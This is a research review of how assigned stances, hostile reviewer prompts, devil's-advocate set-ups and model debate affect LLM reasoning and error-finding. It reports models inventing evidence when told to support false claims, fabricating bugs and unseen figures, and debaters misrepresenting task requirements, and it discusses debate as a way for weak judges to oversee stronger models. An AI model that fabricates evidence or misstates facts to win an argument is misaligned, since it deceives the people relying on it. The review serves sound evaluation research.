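Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B had supported false claims, along with the reasoning behind them. In 57% of cases the model expressed doubt in its chain of thought. In most of those, it made small factual errors while collecting evidence and then built on them. In 43% of all cases it picked out favourable information, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. In about 12% it invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article or report.

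The researchers describe the resulting arguments as coherent and confident. This suggests that when these models had to support something false, they went wrong mainly in their premises, as with "Only birds lay eggs". The evidence is limited, because nobody checked separately whether each conclusion followed from its premises. If the models did err mainly in their premises, a prosecution speech from one of them is more likely to contain an invented fact, such as a camera that didn't exist, than an obviously bad inference.

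### Proofs of false theorems

In mathematics, a prompt can fix the conclusion and a checker can still tell whether the proof is valid. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) took 501 problems from 2025 competitions and altered each to ask for a proof of something false. GPT-5-mini wrote the alterations, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked them. One original problem asks for every function f, defined on the integers from 10¹⁰⁰ upwards and with integer values, that satisfies f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y). The altered version asks for a proof that a nonzero function satisfies these conditions, though none does.

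Any "proof" of a false theorem contains a mistake, so every attempt to supply one is bad reasoning. GPT-5 tried to prove the false statement in 28.5% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 33.1%, Grok 4 in 43.0% and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 70.1%. Otherwise, the model identified the flaw or went back to the original theorem. Models that were better at the original problems generally produced fewer false proofs, so newer models would probably do better than these.

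The models also did worse on problems that were too hard for them. On problems that required a written proof, GPT-5 "proved" 20.8% of the false versions when it could solve the original and 47.2% when it couldn't. This fits the idea that a fixed conclusion does the most damage when a model has little true material to work with, but the model may also have failed to realise that the theorem was false.

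Petrov and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each false statement. It attempted the proof 97.7% of the time, which they take as clear evidence that the prompt determines which side the model argues. This result shows that the model will attempt either proof, but not that it could tell which statement was true.

In a more convincing experiment, they told DeepSeek-V3.1 to check that a problem was correct before solving it, and its rate of false proofs fell by 34 points, to about half. The model could evidently find many of these flaws when told to look for them, so a lack of mathematical ability can't explain all of its false proofs. Nobody gave the models a neutral prompt asking whether the theorem was true, which would show how many of the false proofs result from the order to prove it.

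### Do models reason like partisans?

People often reason towards conclusions that suit them, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. If language models had learned this from human writing, even a slight nudge towards one side might trigger it. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political experiments from 2013 to 2016 using ten models and found no such pattern.

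In one of the original experiments, participants gave their opinion of a 2007 US energy law. Some first learned that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, which moved their opinions towards their party's position. Pate and colleagues gave the models the same materials, without a persona, and compared how the models' and people's opinions shifted across the experimental conditions. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if models and people rank the conditions in the same order and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The highest value for any model in any study was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, and most were far lower.

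These results count against the idea that models behave like human partisans, but they are much weaker evidence about assigned stances. The experiments worked on people by appealing to party loyalty, and a model without a persona has no party. A prompt telling a model to argue for the prosecution states the conclusion outright, so it doesn't depend on loyalty. A low correlation also doesn't show that the cues had no effect, since they may have affected the models in some other way. And the data have large gaps, because seven of the ten models left too many questions unanswered in at least one study.

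Giving a model a persona may change the result. Pate and colleagues cite two 2025 papers that found behaviour similar to motivated reasoning, one by Dash and colleagues on political and demographic personas and one by Cho and colleagues on legal roles with a goal. But when Pate and colleagues added demographic personas to one of their own experiments, the models still didn't match the human results.

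In two of the study's experiments, people and models rated a policy and the arguments for and against it. People's opinions of the policy closely followed their ratings of the arguments, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.90. Every model had lower correlations, including o3-mini, which was the most consistent across both experiments at 0.67 and 0.66. A model's conclusion can therefore differ from its own assessment of the arguments even when nobody has told it what to conclude.

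### Roles without a side

The prompt "You are a prosecutor; argue that Pell is guilty" assigns both a role and a conclusion, and the role alone might worsen the model's reasoning. Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) showed in *Bias Runs Deep* that this could happen in older models. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 personas such as "a religious person" and tested it on 24 sets of questions in subjects like maths, law and medicine. The model scored 33% lower on average as "a physically-disabled person" than as "an able-bodied person". More than half of the errors under the first persona were refusals in which the model cited the disability. In the rest, it reasoned worse without comment. GPT-4-Turbo did better, but 42% of the personas still lowered its scores on some of the tests.

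More recent studies disagree about whether roles still do this. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that even flattering roles can hurt. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a brief expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, the small model Mistral-7B correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when told to be a maths expert. The same personas made models better at writing and at extracting information from text. For models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, any persona raised the overall score on a set of open-ended tasks, perhaps because a longer prompt led to more thorough reasoning.

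*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for expert roles, which usually helped or made no significant difference. But irrelevant details in a persona lowered performance by almost 30 percentage points in some cases, and the researchers' attempts to prevent this worked only for the largest models. So if a model reasons worse as a prosecutor than with no role, the cause may be the wording of the role rather than the side it has to argue. Comparing its reasoning as a prosecutor with its reasoning as a lawyer who has no side would separate the two effects.

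## Do models told to find fault find real faults or invent them?

Asking a model for a hostile review also assigns it a stance, that the work is bad. A model pushed to criticise usually catches more real faults, but it also objects to more work that is fine. The share of its objections that are baseless depends heavily on the model and on whether it has to produce evidence.

Most of this evidence comes from prompts that demand more detail, such as an explanation or a proposed correction, not from instructions to be hostile. Only one of the studies below gave a model a harsh role, and it reported only scores for that role, which don't show whether the criticisms were true.

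### Threshold and discrimination

Suppose a researcher has 100 draft reports, 20 of which contain a serious error, and asks a model to flag the faulty ones. With a neutral prompt, the model flags 60% of the faulty drafts (hits) and 10% of the sound ones (false alarms). With a hostile prompt, it flags 85% of the faulty drafts and 40% of the sound ones. It now catches 17 faulty drafts instead of 12, but wrongly flags 32 sound ones instead of 8. The share of flagged drafts that are faulty falls from 60% to 35%.

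Two different changes could produce these numbers. The model might need less evidence before it complains, or it might have become worse at telling good drafts from bad ones. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two. It assumes that each draft gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty drafts usually give more, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer complains whenever the evidence passes a threshold. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then:

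d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The measure d′ is the distance between the two curves, and a reviewer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell good work from bad. The measure c is the position of the threshold, which is positive for a reviewer who tends not to report faults and negative for one who tends to report them.

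| Reviewer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60% | 10% | 1.54 | 0.51 |
| Hostile | 85% | 40% | 1.29 | −0.39 |

In this hypothetical case, the hostile prompt both lowered the model's threshold for reporting a fault and made it worse at telling real faults from false ones. If only the threshold had changed, d′ would have stayed at 1.54, and the model would have had a 31% false alarm rate at its 85% hit rate. The other nine percentage points of false alarms came from the loss of discrimination. A lower threshold can be useful when a missed fault could kill people, as in checking a bridge design, but a loss of discrimination has no such benefit.

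### Asking for explanations and fixes

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often models find real faults and how often they invent them, using more than 700 programming tasks. Each task had a written description, a correct program and a version with a bug. Five models had to decide whether each program met its description, without running it. They were given one of three prompts. The simplest required only a yes or no, the second also required a brief explanation, and the full prompt required an explanation and corrected code whenever the answer was no. None of the prompts included an instruction to be harsh.

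The table shows the results for the largest set of tasks, a collection of Python exercises called MBPP. The d′ values come from applying the formula above to the rejection rates.

| Model | Correct code rejected, yes/no prompt | Correct code rejected, full prompt | Buggy code rejected, yes/no prompt | Buggy code rejected, full prompt | d′, yes/no prompt | d′, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
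| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 87.9% | 96.3% | about 100% | 2.15 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 39.6% | 89.7% | 92.3% | 1.66 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 62.3% | 93.4% | 94.6% | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 74.3% | 94.8% | 95.7% | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 88.2% | 96.4% | 98.1% | 1.14 | 0.89 |

With the full prompt, GPT-4o rejected 100% of the buggy programs, so its d′ can't be calculated (z(100%) is infinite). A change of threshold alone could still explain its results, since keeping its d′ of 2.15 while rejecting 88% of the correct programs would require rejecting more than 99.9% of the buggy ones. The two open-weight models, Mistral and Llama, became somewhat worse at telling correct programs from buggy ones. For Gemini and Claude, the full prompt made little difference to either measure. When Jin and Chen ran the full prompt again for a later experiment,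 Gemini rejected only 30.1% of the correct programs, fewer than with the yes/no prompt.

More reasoning is unlikely to have caused the extra rejections, because the verdict comes before any explanation in all three prompts. Asking GPT-4o to explain its verdict afterward was enough on its own to raise its false alarms from 35.9% to 74.1%. The full prompt may also suggest that the answer is no, because everything it asks for after the verdict applies only in that case.

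The researchers then sorted 4,190 explanations that models had given for rejecting correct programs:

- 48.2% claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the program would fail
- 14.1% added a requirement that the description did not contain
- 13.2% alleged a mistake at a boundary, such as "<" where the program needed "≤"
- 11.7% misread the description

Complaints about style or speed were rare, so the models were mostly alleging bugs that didn't exist. Some of these objections may be fairer than they look, because a description can have several reasonable readings and the reference program follows only one. This could partly explain why Claude rejected more than half of the correct MBPP programs even with the yes/no prompt.

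A model can also correctly reject code but explain the bug badly. With the full prompt, the models nearly always described the symptoms of a real bug correctly, but GPT-4o named the right type of bug in only 58% to 71% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Those percentages probably understate the quality of the explanations. In one example, a digit-counting loop stopped when a number reached 12 instead of 0. The model pointed to the faulty condition and described the correct one, but its explanation counted as a mismatch because it called the bug "missing logic" instead of a wrong value.

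### When the answer key is wrong

Tests can show whether a short program works, but a human grader usually has to judge whether a mathematical proof is correct, and graders miss errors. A fault that a model seems to have invented in a proof may therefore be a real one that nobody had noticed.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested a method that checks a proof several times and rejects it if any check reports an error. In the best version, the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once it finds an error. The prompts tell the model to look closely at a particular part, but they don't assign it a hostile role.

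A severe rule can improve discrimination as well as lower the threshold. Suppose three copies of the neutral reviewer from the invented case check each draft independently, and one complaint is enough to fail it. The rule would fail 94% of faulty drafts (1 − 0.4³) and 27% of sound ones (1 − 0.9³), raising d′ from 1.54 to 2.13. Real copies of a model miss many of the same errors, so the actual gain should be smaller. On 1,000 graded olympiad-level solutions, the rule raised GPT-5-mini's hits from about 66% to 82% and its false alarms from 8% to 15%, so d′ rose from about 1.8 to 1.9. A majority vote among the checks barely helped, because most checks miss a subtle error and outvote the one that finds it.

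The actual improvement is even larger. Huang and colleagues read a sample of the models' objections to proofs with full marks and sorted them by whether each objection was right.

| Model | Objections read | Critical error in the proof | Minor error | Baseless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

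For the three stronger models, 27 of the 50 objections identified a critical error that the graders had missed, and only 8 were baseless. For the small Qwen model, 18 of 20 were baseless. The samples are small, and the researchers were judging the output of their own method, but neither problem could easily explain so large a gap. A strong model can therefore find real errors using the same procedure that leads a weak model to invent them. False-alarm rates from older or smaller models, including most of those in the code-review study, may be a poor guide to current models.

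Criticism of research papers has the same problem, because no list of a paper's weaknesses is complete. In *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.6 act as five sceptics who specialise in scope, methodology, theory, reproducibility and fairness. Each sceptic quotes evidence for a concern, another copy replies on behalf of the paper's authors, and the sceptic then revises the concern or withdraws it. The researchers compared the surviving criticisms with weaknesses that human reviewers or later papers had identified. Only 40.3% matched, which would suggest that most of the criticism was wrong. But when the researchers read 100 of the unmatched criticisms, they found that:

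- 40 described a real weakness more narrowly than the human critics had
- 27 were plausible, but nobody had recorded them
- 20 repeated a limitation that the paper already admitted
- 13 were wrong, for example because they made up statistics or complained that the paper lacked a comparison that was in its supplement

If 13% of all the unmatched criticisms were wrong and the matched ones were right, about 8% of the system's output was false. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the researchers were again checking their own system and "plausible" is an easy standard to meet. But each sceptic saw only 12,000 characters of the paper, so some of the false complaints about missing material could be about text the researchers had cut off.

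The researchers told these sceptics to be "rigorous but fair" and to raise only concerns that they could ground in the text. Their critical role still shaped what they complained about. Concerns about fairness made up 18.5% of the system's criticisms but only 0.9% of the weaknesses on the human list, though human reviewers may well neglect fairness. When the researchers let the sceptics pursue each concern one level deeper, the number of follow-up branches nearly tripled. The share of criticisms that matched a known weakness fell from 40.3% to 22.1%, while the share of known weaknesses that the sceptics found rose by only about one percentage point. Someone still has to read the extra criticisms, though many of them may have been too narrow to match a known weakness rather than false.

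### A second look or a second reviewer

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used a more controlled set of faults. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, with five errors planted in each. Claude, two Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5.4 reviewed them under ten set-ups, none of which assigned a hostile role. Depending on the set-up, only 21% to 35% of the objections matched a planted error.

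The rest counted as false alarms, but Song did not check them by hand, and some could be genuine defects in Claude's original work. A keyword search attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from the Gemini and GPT reviewers to the reviewer's own bias. In 136 of these, the reviewer objected that a tool or feature did not exist, perhaps because the reviewer's training data did not cover it. Such errors come from missing knowledge rather than from trying to find fault, and a reviewer from another company may be especially prone to them.

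Reviewers' severity ratings did not help much in spotting false alarms. The Gemini and GPT reviewers labelled 70.0% of their correct objections and 54.7% of their false ones as major or critical.

Asking Claude to review its work a second time in the same conversation lowered the share of its objections that were correct from 26% to 21%, and the share of planted errors it found from 28% to 23%. These figures are uncertain because the original transcripts of Claude's reviews no longer exist. But they are consistent with the success of parallel checks on proofs, where no check could see the results of the others. A reviewer who has already listed the obvious faults and has to produce more may have little left except weak ones.

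A second independent reviewer was more useful. GPT-5.4 and a fresh copy of Claude, reviewing once each, found 85 of the 150 planted errors between them, while two fresh copies of Claude found 64. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models.

### Requiring evidence

If baseless objections tend to be vague, requiring a model to support each objection should remove many of the baseless ones. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) tried this with two agents, both running Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reviewer lists the problems in a piece of code, and a critic checks whether each problem is real and whether the reviewer missed any. They go back and forth until they agree. Neither prompt is hostile, despite the paper's title. The reviewer's prompt asks a "senior software engineer"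 to flag bugs and cite specific lines.

The researchers had the pair review 100 real code changes, and GPT-5.2 compared the pair's comments with those of the human reviewers. They scored each method by F1, which combines what share of its comments matched a human reviewer's and what share of the human reviewers' concerns it found. The pair scored 0.457, worse than a single reviewer (0.495).

In two examples, the reviewer and critic agreed too easily, which led them to invent faults in one and suppress a real fault in the other. In the first, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three tentative concerns. The critic accepted all of them and added another speculative bug, and GPT-5.2 judged three of the five final comments to be fabricated. In the second, the critic raised a real bug but dropped it after the reviewer rejected it without citing any code.

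Qiu and Gill then changed the critic's options so that it could agree, disagree by citing code that contradicts the reviewer, or raise a concern without such code. The reviewer had to answer a concern by citing code that confirmed the bug or ruled it out. The score rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods they compared. They designed the change after studying failures on the same benchmark they tested it on, so part of the improvement may not carry over to other code. GPT-5.2 could also mark a valid comment as wrong because no human reviewer had made it.

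A critic reviewing a program can test its objection as well as cite code. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, Jin and Chen's filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the description. The filter changes the verdict to accept if both versions pass and behave identically, since the fix was then unnecessary, or if the original passes and the "fixed" version fails. If only the fixed version passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the model gets up to two more attempts.

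With the filter, the five models rejected an average of 28.9% of correct programs on MBPP, down from 69.0%, and 16.3% on HumanEval, another set of tasks, down from 54.8%. In most cases, the filter also led them to accept slightly more buggy programs. Part of the improvement comes from the filter's design, because it uses the same tests that define which programs are correct. A team with tests that good has less need for a model's opinion. The more useful lesson is that when a model proposes a fix, a computer can check what would otherwise be a vague complaint.

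Baseless objections do the most damage when another model acts on them automatically. In one task that Qiu and Gill describe, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a function separately, which had nothing to do with the request. The critic let this pass, the coding agent rewrote the function, and its solution failed the tests. In another task, the critic noticed that a fix addressed only a symptom, and the agent went on to find the real cause. Overall, the reviews did more good than harm. With them, the agent solved 75.2% of 500 real software problems, compared with 71.6% without them, but it processed about 4.5 times as much text.

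Whether fault-finding helps depends on the task. In *TriAdReview* (2026), a small study of 75 runs, adversarial review by other models improved security audits by 27.6% and generated code by 20.8%, but made results 7.5% worse on tasks that called for completeness, because the reviewers favoured simplification. A reviewer looking for things to remove can make a document worse even if each complaint sounds reasonable.

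### Lenient scores and a harsh role

Without special instructions, models that review research papers tend to be too generous. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review 165 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Human reviewers gave the clear rejections an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clear acceptances 6.8. The models' average scores were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group.

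They were also poor at finding errors. Alharbi changed 145 details in 55 papers so that each contradicted something else in the same paper, for example by altering a speed-up in the abstract from 2.25 to 2.5 times. The models found 12.1% of these errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% with one that told them to cross-check numbers and figures. The second prompt again demanded detail, not hostility. Alharbi reports no false-alarm rate, so the models may have found more errors because they checked more carefully or just because they flagged more problems overall.

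Even these lenient reviewers, when given only a paper's text, described figures they had not seen in half of their reviews. The review form had a field for comments on figures, with instructions to write "not assessable" if there were none. Having a field to fill was apparently enough to make the models invent something, much as being asked for an explanation led GPT-4o to reject correct code.

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, found similar leniency in GPT-5-mini. Across 1,441 papers from two conferences, it gave an average score of 6.86, compared with 5.70 from human reviewers. The gap was largest for the weakest papers. Of 500 papers that ICLR 2023 had rejected, 479 met the researchers' score threshold for acceptance. The prompt had asked the model to be critical and supplied example papers for each score.

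In another test, the researchers told the model to review the ICLR papers as "the most critical reviewer on a top-tier program committee" and to assume that most submissions were mediocre or flawed.

| Score | Standard prompt | Harsh role |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 7% |
| 5 | 15% | 13% |
| 6 | 32% | 73% |
| 8 | 50% | 7% |

The harsh role lowered the average score from about 6.8 to 5.8, close to the human average for the full set of papers. By that measure, it corrected the leniency, but almost entirely by turning 8s into 6s. The share of papers scoring 5 or less rose only from 18% to 20%, although the conference had rejected about half of all the papers. Nearly three-quarters of the papers now had the same score, so an editor could learn less from the scores about which papers were better. In signal detection terms, the role clearly moved the threshold, but there is little sign that it improved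 discrimination.

Model reviewers are not always lenient, however. In the code-review study, models given a plain yes/no prompt rejected 35% to 75% of the correct MBPP programs, so a harsh role there would add to an existing bias instead of offsetting it. The difference may come from the question. If a model is asked whether a program meets its description, one suspected bug is enough to answer "no", whereas a model reviewing a paper can list several weaknesses and still give it an 8.

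Zhu and colleagues report how the harsh role changed the scores, but not whether the weaknesses the model listed were real. Testing this would require having the same model review papers with and without known errors in both roles, and checking every objection by hand.

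## Do opposing roles in a group of models improve the final answer?

Opposing roles sometimes improve the final answer, depending on what they are compared with. A judge who hears two models argue opposite sides is usually more accurate than one who hears a single model argue a randomly assigned side. Compared with asking one good model for its own answer, debate has improved accuracy in some experiments and greatly reduced it in others.

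The models in these experiments got their roles from prompts. Training a model to win debates raises separate problems.

### How the set-ups work

In a competitive debate, each model writes an opening argument for its assigned answer, reads its opponent's argument and replies, usually for two or three rounds. A judge then reads the transcript and picks an answer. A consultancy works the same way with only one model. Researchers usually assign that model the correct answer half the time, so the judge can't simply trust it.

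In a devil's advocate set-up, one model answers the question freely, a second has to disagree with that answer, whatever it is, and a judge decides between them. Only the second model has an assigned stance. Some researchers instead use a critic that can agree with the first answer. This makes a useful comparison because the critic has no assigned stance.

If the first model is right 80% of the time, a devil's advocate forced to always disagree with it will argue for a wrong answer at least 80% of the time, and the judge has to reject each of those arguments.

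Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Should we be going MAD?*, tested opposing roles with GPT-3.5. In one method, an "angel" answers the question, a "devil" contradicts it, and a judge decides. Averaged over all their datasets, the final answers were less accurate than the angel's first attempt. The researchers then added a line to the devil's prompt, "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time", and varied X. On 376 questions from the US medical licensing exam, more agreement raised accuracy by about 15%. On a larger set of medical questions, setting X to 90 took the method from the worst they had tested to the best.

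The pattern reversed on 50 arithmetic problems designed so that the intuitive answer is wrong. A devil that disagreed strongly was more useful on these problems because the first answer was more likely to be a mistake. The 90% setting also carried over to GPT-4, but not to the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B. These models are old, but automatic disagreement will still be a bad policy for any model that is usually right.

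A prompt can also make a model more or less inclined to disagree, without requiring it to oppose every answer. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) wrote eight such prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker", who reasons independently and disagrees when there is cause, to a "peacemaker", who seeks harmony even at the expense of accuracy. Pairs of models (Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B or one of each) then discussed multiple-choice questions. The worst pairs were usually two very agreeable models, and the best usually mixed the two dispositions. The best and worst combinations differed by at most 5.9 percentage points, so the choice didn't matter very much.

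Mixing personalities was not always best. When Qwen and Llama discussed commonsense questions, the best combination was two troublemakers, which got 82.1% correct, but Qwen alone got 85.5%. Adding a judge helped more than assigning personalities. Without any personality prompts, it raised the pair's accuracy from 81.0% to 86.5%.

### Two advocates compared with one

Much of the early evidence for debate comes from two 2024 papers, by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues. In the main experiments by Khan and colleagues, the judge answered questions about a passage that only the debaters could read, and human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. Kenton and colleagues also tested maths, code and logic, with weak models judging stronger ones. They found smaller gains over consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky,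 Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the advantage also weakens when the judge can read the passage. Some of the early benefit may therefore have come from debaters supplying quotations rather than exposing each other's bad arguments.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a subject where people already had strong opinions. They recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and asked them whether specific claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Each person answered, read arguments from and questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, then answered again. The models had reference sources to cite. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

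The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last two rows combine results that the paper reports separately for judges who initially agreed with the consultant and those who initially disagreed.

| Set-up | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all sessions | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Consultant assigned the correct answer | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Consultant assigned the wrong answer | 60.9% | 37.4% |

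Debate was better than consultancy by 10 percentage points, mainly because a consultant with the wrong answer was so damaging.

But a consultant who argued for the correct answer was more helpful than a debate. By a rough calculation, a consultant who did so about 70% of the time would have led to the same accuracy as the debates. A good model that picks its own side could be right more often than that on many questions. Debate is therefore most useful when there is no reason to trust the speaker to pick the right side.

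The benefit also varied between judges. Those with mainstream views were 15 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. For sceptics the difference was about 5 points, which could be due to chance. Debate was also better than consultancy for every kind of model judge that the researchers tried, including Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that was 19 points more accurate with debate.

### Competitive debate compared with a single model

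Beating a random advocate is a fairly weak test, and many developers will want to know whether debate beats one model working alone. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, asked models to find errors in GPT-4's work on three tasks: writing maths problems to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question is answerable. Different models tend to miss different errors, so a judge that could always side with whichever model was right would make 18% to 77% fewer mistakes than the better model alone.

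Competitive debate did not achieve this. The researchers tested six pairings, in which the first model also acted as the judge, and scored them by F2. This is a version of the F1 score that counts missed errors more heavily than false alarms. Competitive debate scored worse than the better single model in every pairing, by about 2, 18, 25, 26, 48 and 57 points. (A caption in the paper gives the losses as 14 to 45 points on four of the six pairs, which doesn't match its main table.)

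Judging from the transcripts, one reason may be that debaters misrepresented the task's requirements to create evidence for their side and used overconfident language, such as calling a response "fundamentally flawed". When another model rated the claims in debates where the two models had initially disagreed, the competitive transcripts had the largest share of claims that the evidence contradicted. This fits the earlier findings that models invent things when they have to defend a false answer.

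The size of the losses is misleading, however. About 62% of the responses contained an error, so a program that answered "error" every time would have an average F2 of about 89, higher than any model or debate method in the main results. The table shows how many responses each method flagged on the 140 maths problems, calculated from the published scores. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 were the debaters, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. In consensus debate, which the paper also tested, the models revise their answers until they agree.

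| Method | Faulty responses flagged (of 87) | Sound responses flagged (of 53) | F2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 85 | 44 | 89.1 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 74 | 15 | 84.7 | 80% |
| Competitive debate | 30 | 4 | 39.3 | 56% |
| Consensus debate | 83 | 29 | 90.2 | 76% |
| Collaborative debate | 84 | 32 | 90.5 | 75% |
| Flagging everything | 87 | 53 | 89.1 | 62% |

When GPT-4o mini judged alone, it rejected almost every response. In the competitive debate it accepted about three-quarters of them, perhaps because every faulty response now had a defender. Its ability to tell faulty responses from sound ones barely changed, with a d′ of about 1.04 both times, so on this task the debate mostly lowered the judge's threshold for accepting a response. The judge would have done better by copying the answers of DeepSeek-R1, the better debater, which were right 80% of the time.

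On the answerability task, the same competitive debate flagged 10 of the 87 faulty responses and 10 of the 53 sound ones, which is no better than guessing. GPT-4o mini alone did only slightly better than guessing.

A separate test on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, measured accuracy, so it avoids the problem with F2. With a budget of 16 model calls per question, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 90.8% alone and 56.4% in competitive debate with Llama 3.1 8B. Both models are small, but the scoring method is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

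### Arguing a side without trying to win

Chen and colleagues designed a collaborative form of debate to fix these problems. They still assign each model an answer to defend, but they instruct the models to seek the truth together, apply the same tests to both sides, adopt the opponent's valid points, name a likely flaw in their own argument and state their confidence. A program also checks whether each quotation matches the source word for word.

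The collaborative debates scored higher than the competitive ones in all six pairings. The results ranged from 3 points below the better single model to 4 points above it. In the maths table, the collaborative debate was more accurate than GPT-4o mini but less accurate than DeepSeek-R1.

Checking the quotations contributed very little. For one pairing, removing the check lowered the F2 score from 86.20 to 86.15, and also removing the confidence and self-criticism instructions lowered it only to 85.58. The comparison was slightly unfair to competitive debate, because the collaborative version skipped the debate when both models gave the same initial answer, while the competitive version made one of them argue against its own view. Skipping those debates improved the competitive scores, but they remained below the collaborative ones, even when the collaborative models had to debate every question.

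Telling a model to win therefore seems to do more damage than assigning it a side. Anyone who wants a model to argue a case can assign the conclusion in the prompt and still require the model to concede valid points.

### What the cheap-talk result proves

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to doubt competitive debate. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that cost nothing to send, from someone whose interests may differ from the listener's. Suppose, in the case of the missing £500, that the prosecutor and the defence lawyer would make the same two speeches whether or not Pell took the money. The jury would learn nothing about her guilt from the speeches, so a sensible jury would ignore them, and neither lawyer would gain anything by changing what they say. Game theorists call this stable but useless outcome a babbling equilibrium.

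The paper's proposition concerns an ideal judge, who weighs all information correctly. Hearing a debate can't increase this judge's error rate, because the judge can always disregard it. In the worst case, the debaters are babbling and the judge does only as well as with the two models' initial answers alone, so competition by itself doesn't guarantee an improvement.

This does not show that debate must fail, because the same game can have other equilibria in which the arguments are informative. The researchers accept that Khan and Kenton found such cases. The proposition also doesn't explain why judges lost accuracy in the experiments, since they did so by believing claims they should have ignored, and an ideal judge would never lose accuracy by listening.

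The paper's claim that collaborative debate is better in theory depends partly on its definitions. The paper evaluates competitive debate by its worst equilibrium and collaborative debate by its best. It also assumes that collaborative debaters want to inform the judge, but prompting models to have this goal doesn't ensure that they do.

Debaters' arguments are also more informative when they include evidence that a judge can check. Pell's lawyer can show the jury a signed receipt for the motorbike only if there is one, so the jury can learn something from seeing it that it could not learn from a speech. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect debate to work when there are documents, quotations or programs to test.

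### A defence lawyer for a biased judge

Assigning a courtroom role can also correct a judge model's bias towards guilty verdicts. Models that predict criminal verdicts usually get the facts from written judgments, which tend to describe them from the prosecution's point of view. Jeong and Lee (2026) added a defence lawyer in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*. Their judge model considers in turn whether the act fits the definition of an offence, whether something like self-defence justified it, and whether the defendant was responsible. At each step, another copy of the model, acting as the defence lawyer, looks for reasonable doubt, and the judge then reconsiders. If the answer at any step favours the defendant, the case ends in an acquittal.

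The researchers compared the lawyer with a generic critic and with no second role, using Qwen 2.5 7B. A model had created the innocent cases in this test by rewriting real cases. The d′ values come from applying the earlier formula to the conviction rates.

| Second role | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 2.0% | 2.34 |
| Generic critic | 56.4% | 2.0% | 1.89 |
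| Defence lawyer | 23.2% | 21.6% | 1.52 |

The generic critic led to more wrongful convictions. The lawyer prevented many of them but increased wrongful acquittals more than tenfold. If guilty and innocent defendants were equally common, the judge would be wrong slightly more often with the lawyer (22.4%) than without (20.4%). Jeong and Lee call the lawyer a counterweight, not an aid to reasoning. They consider the trade worthwhile because a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal.

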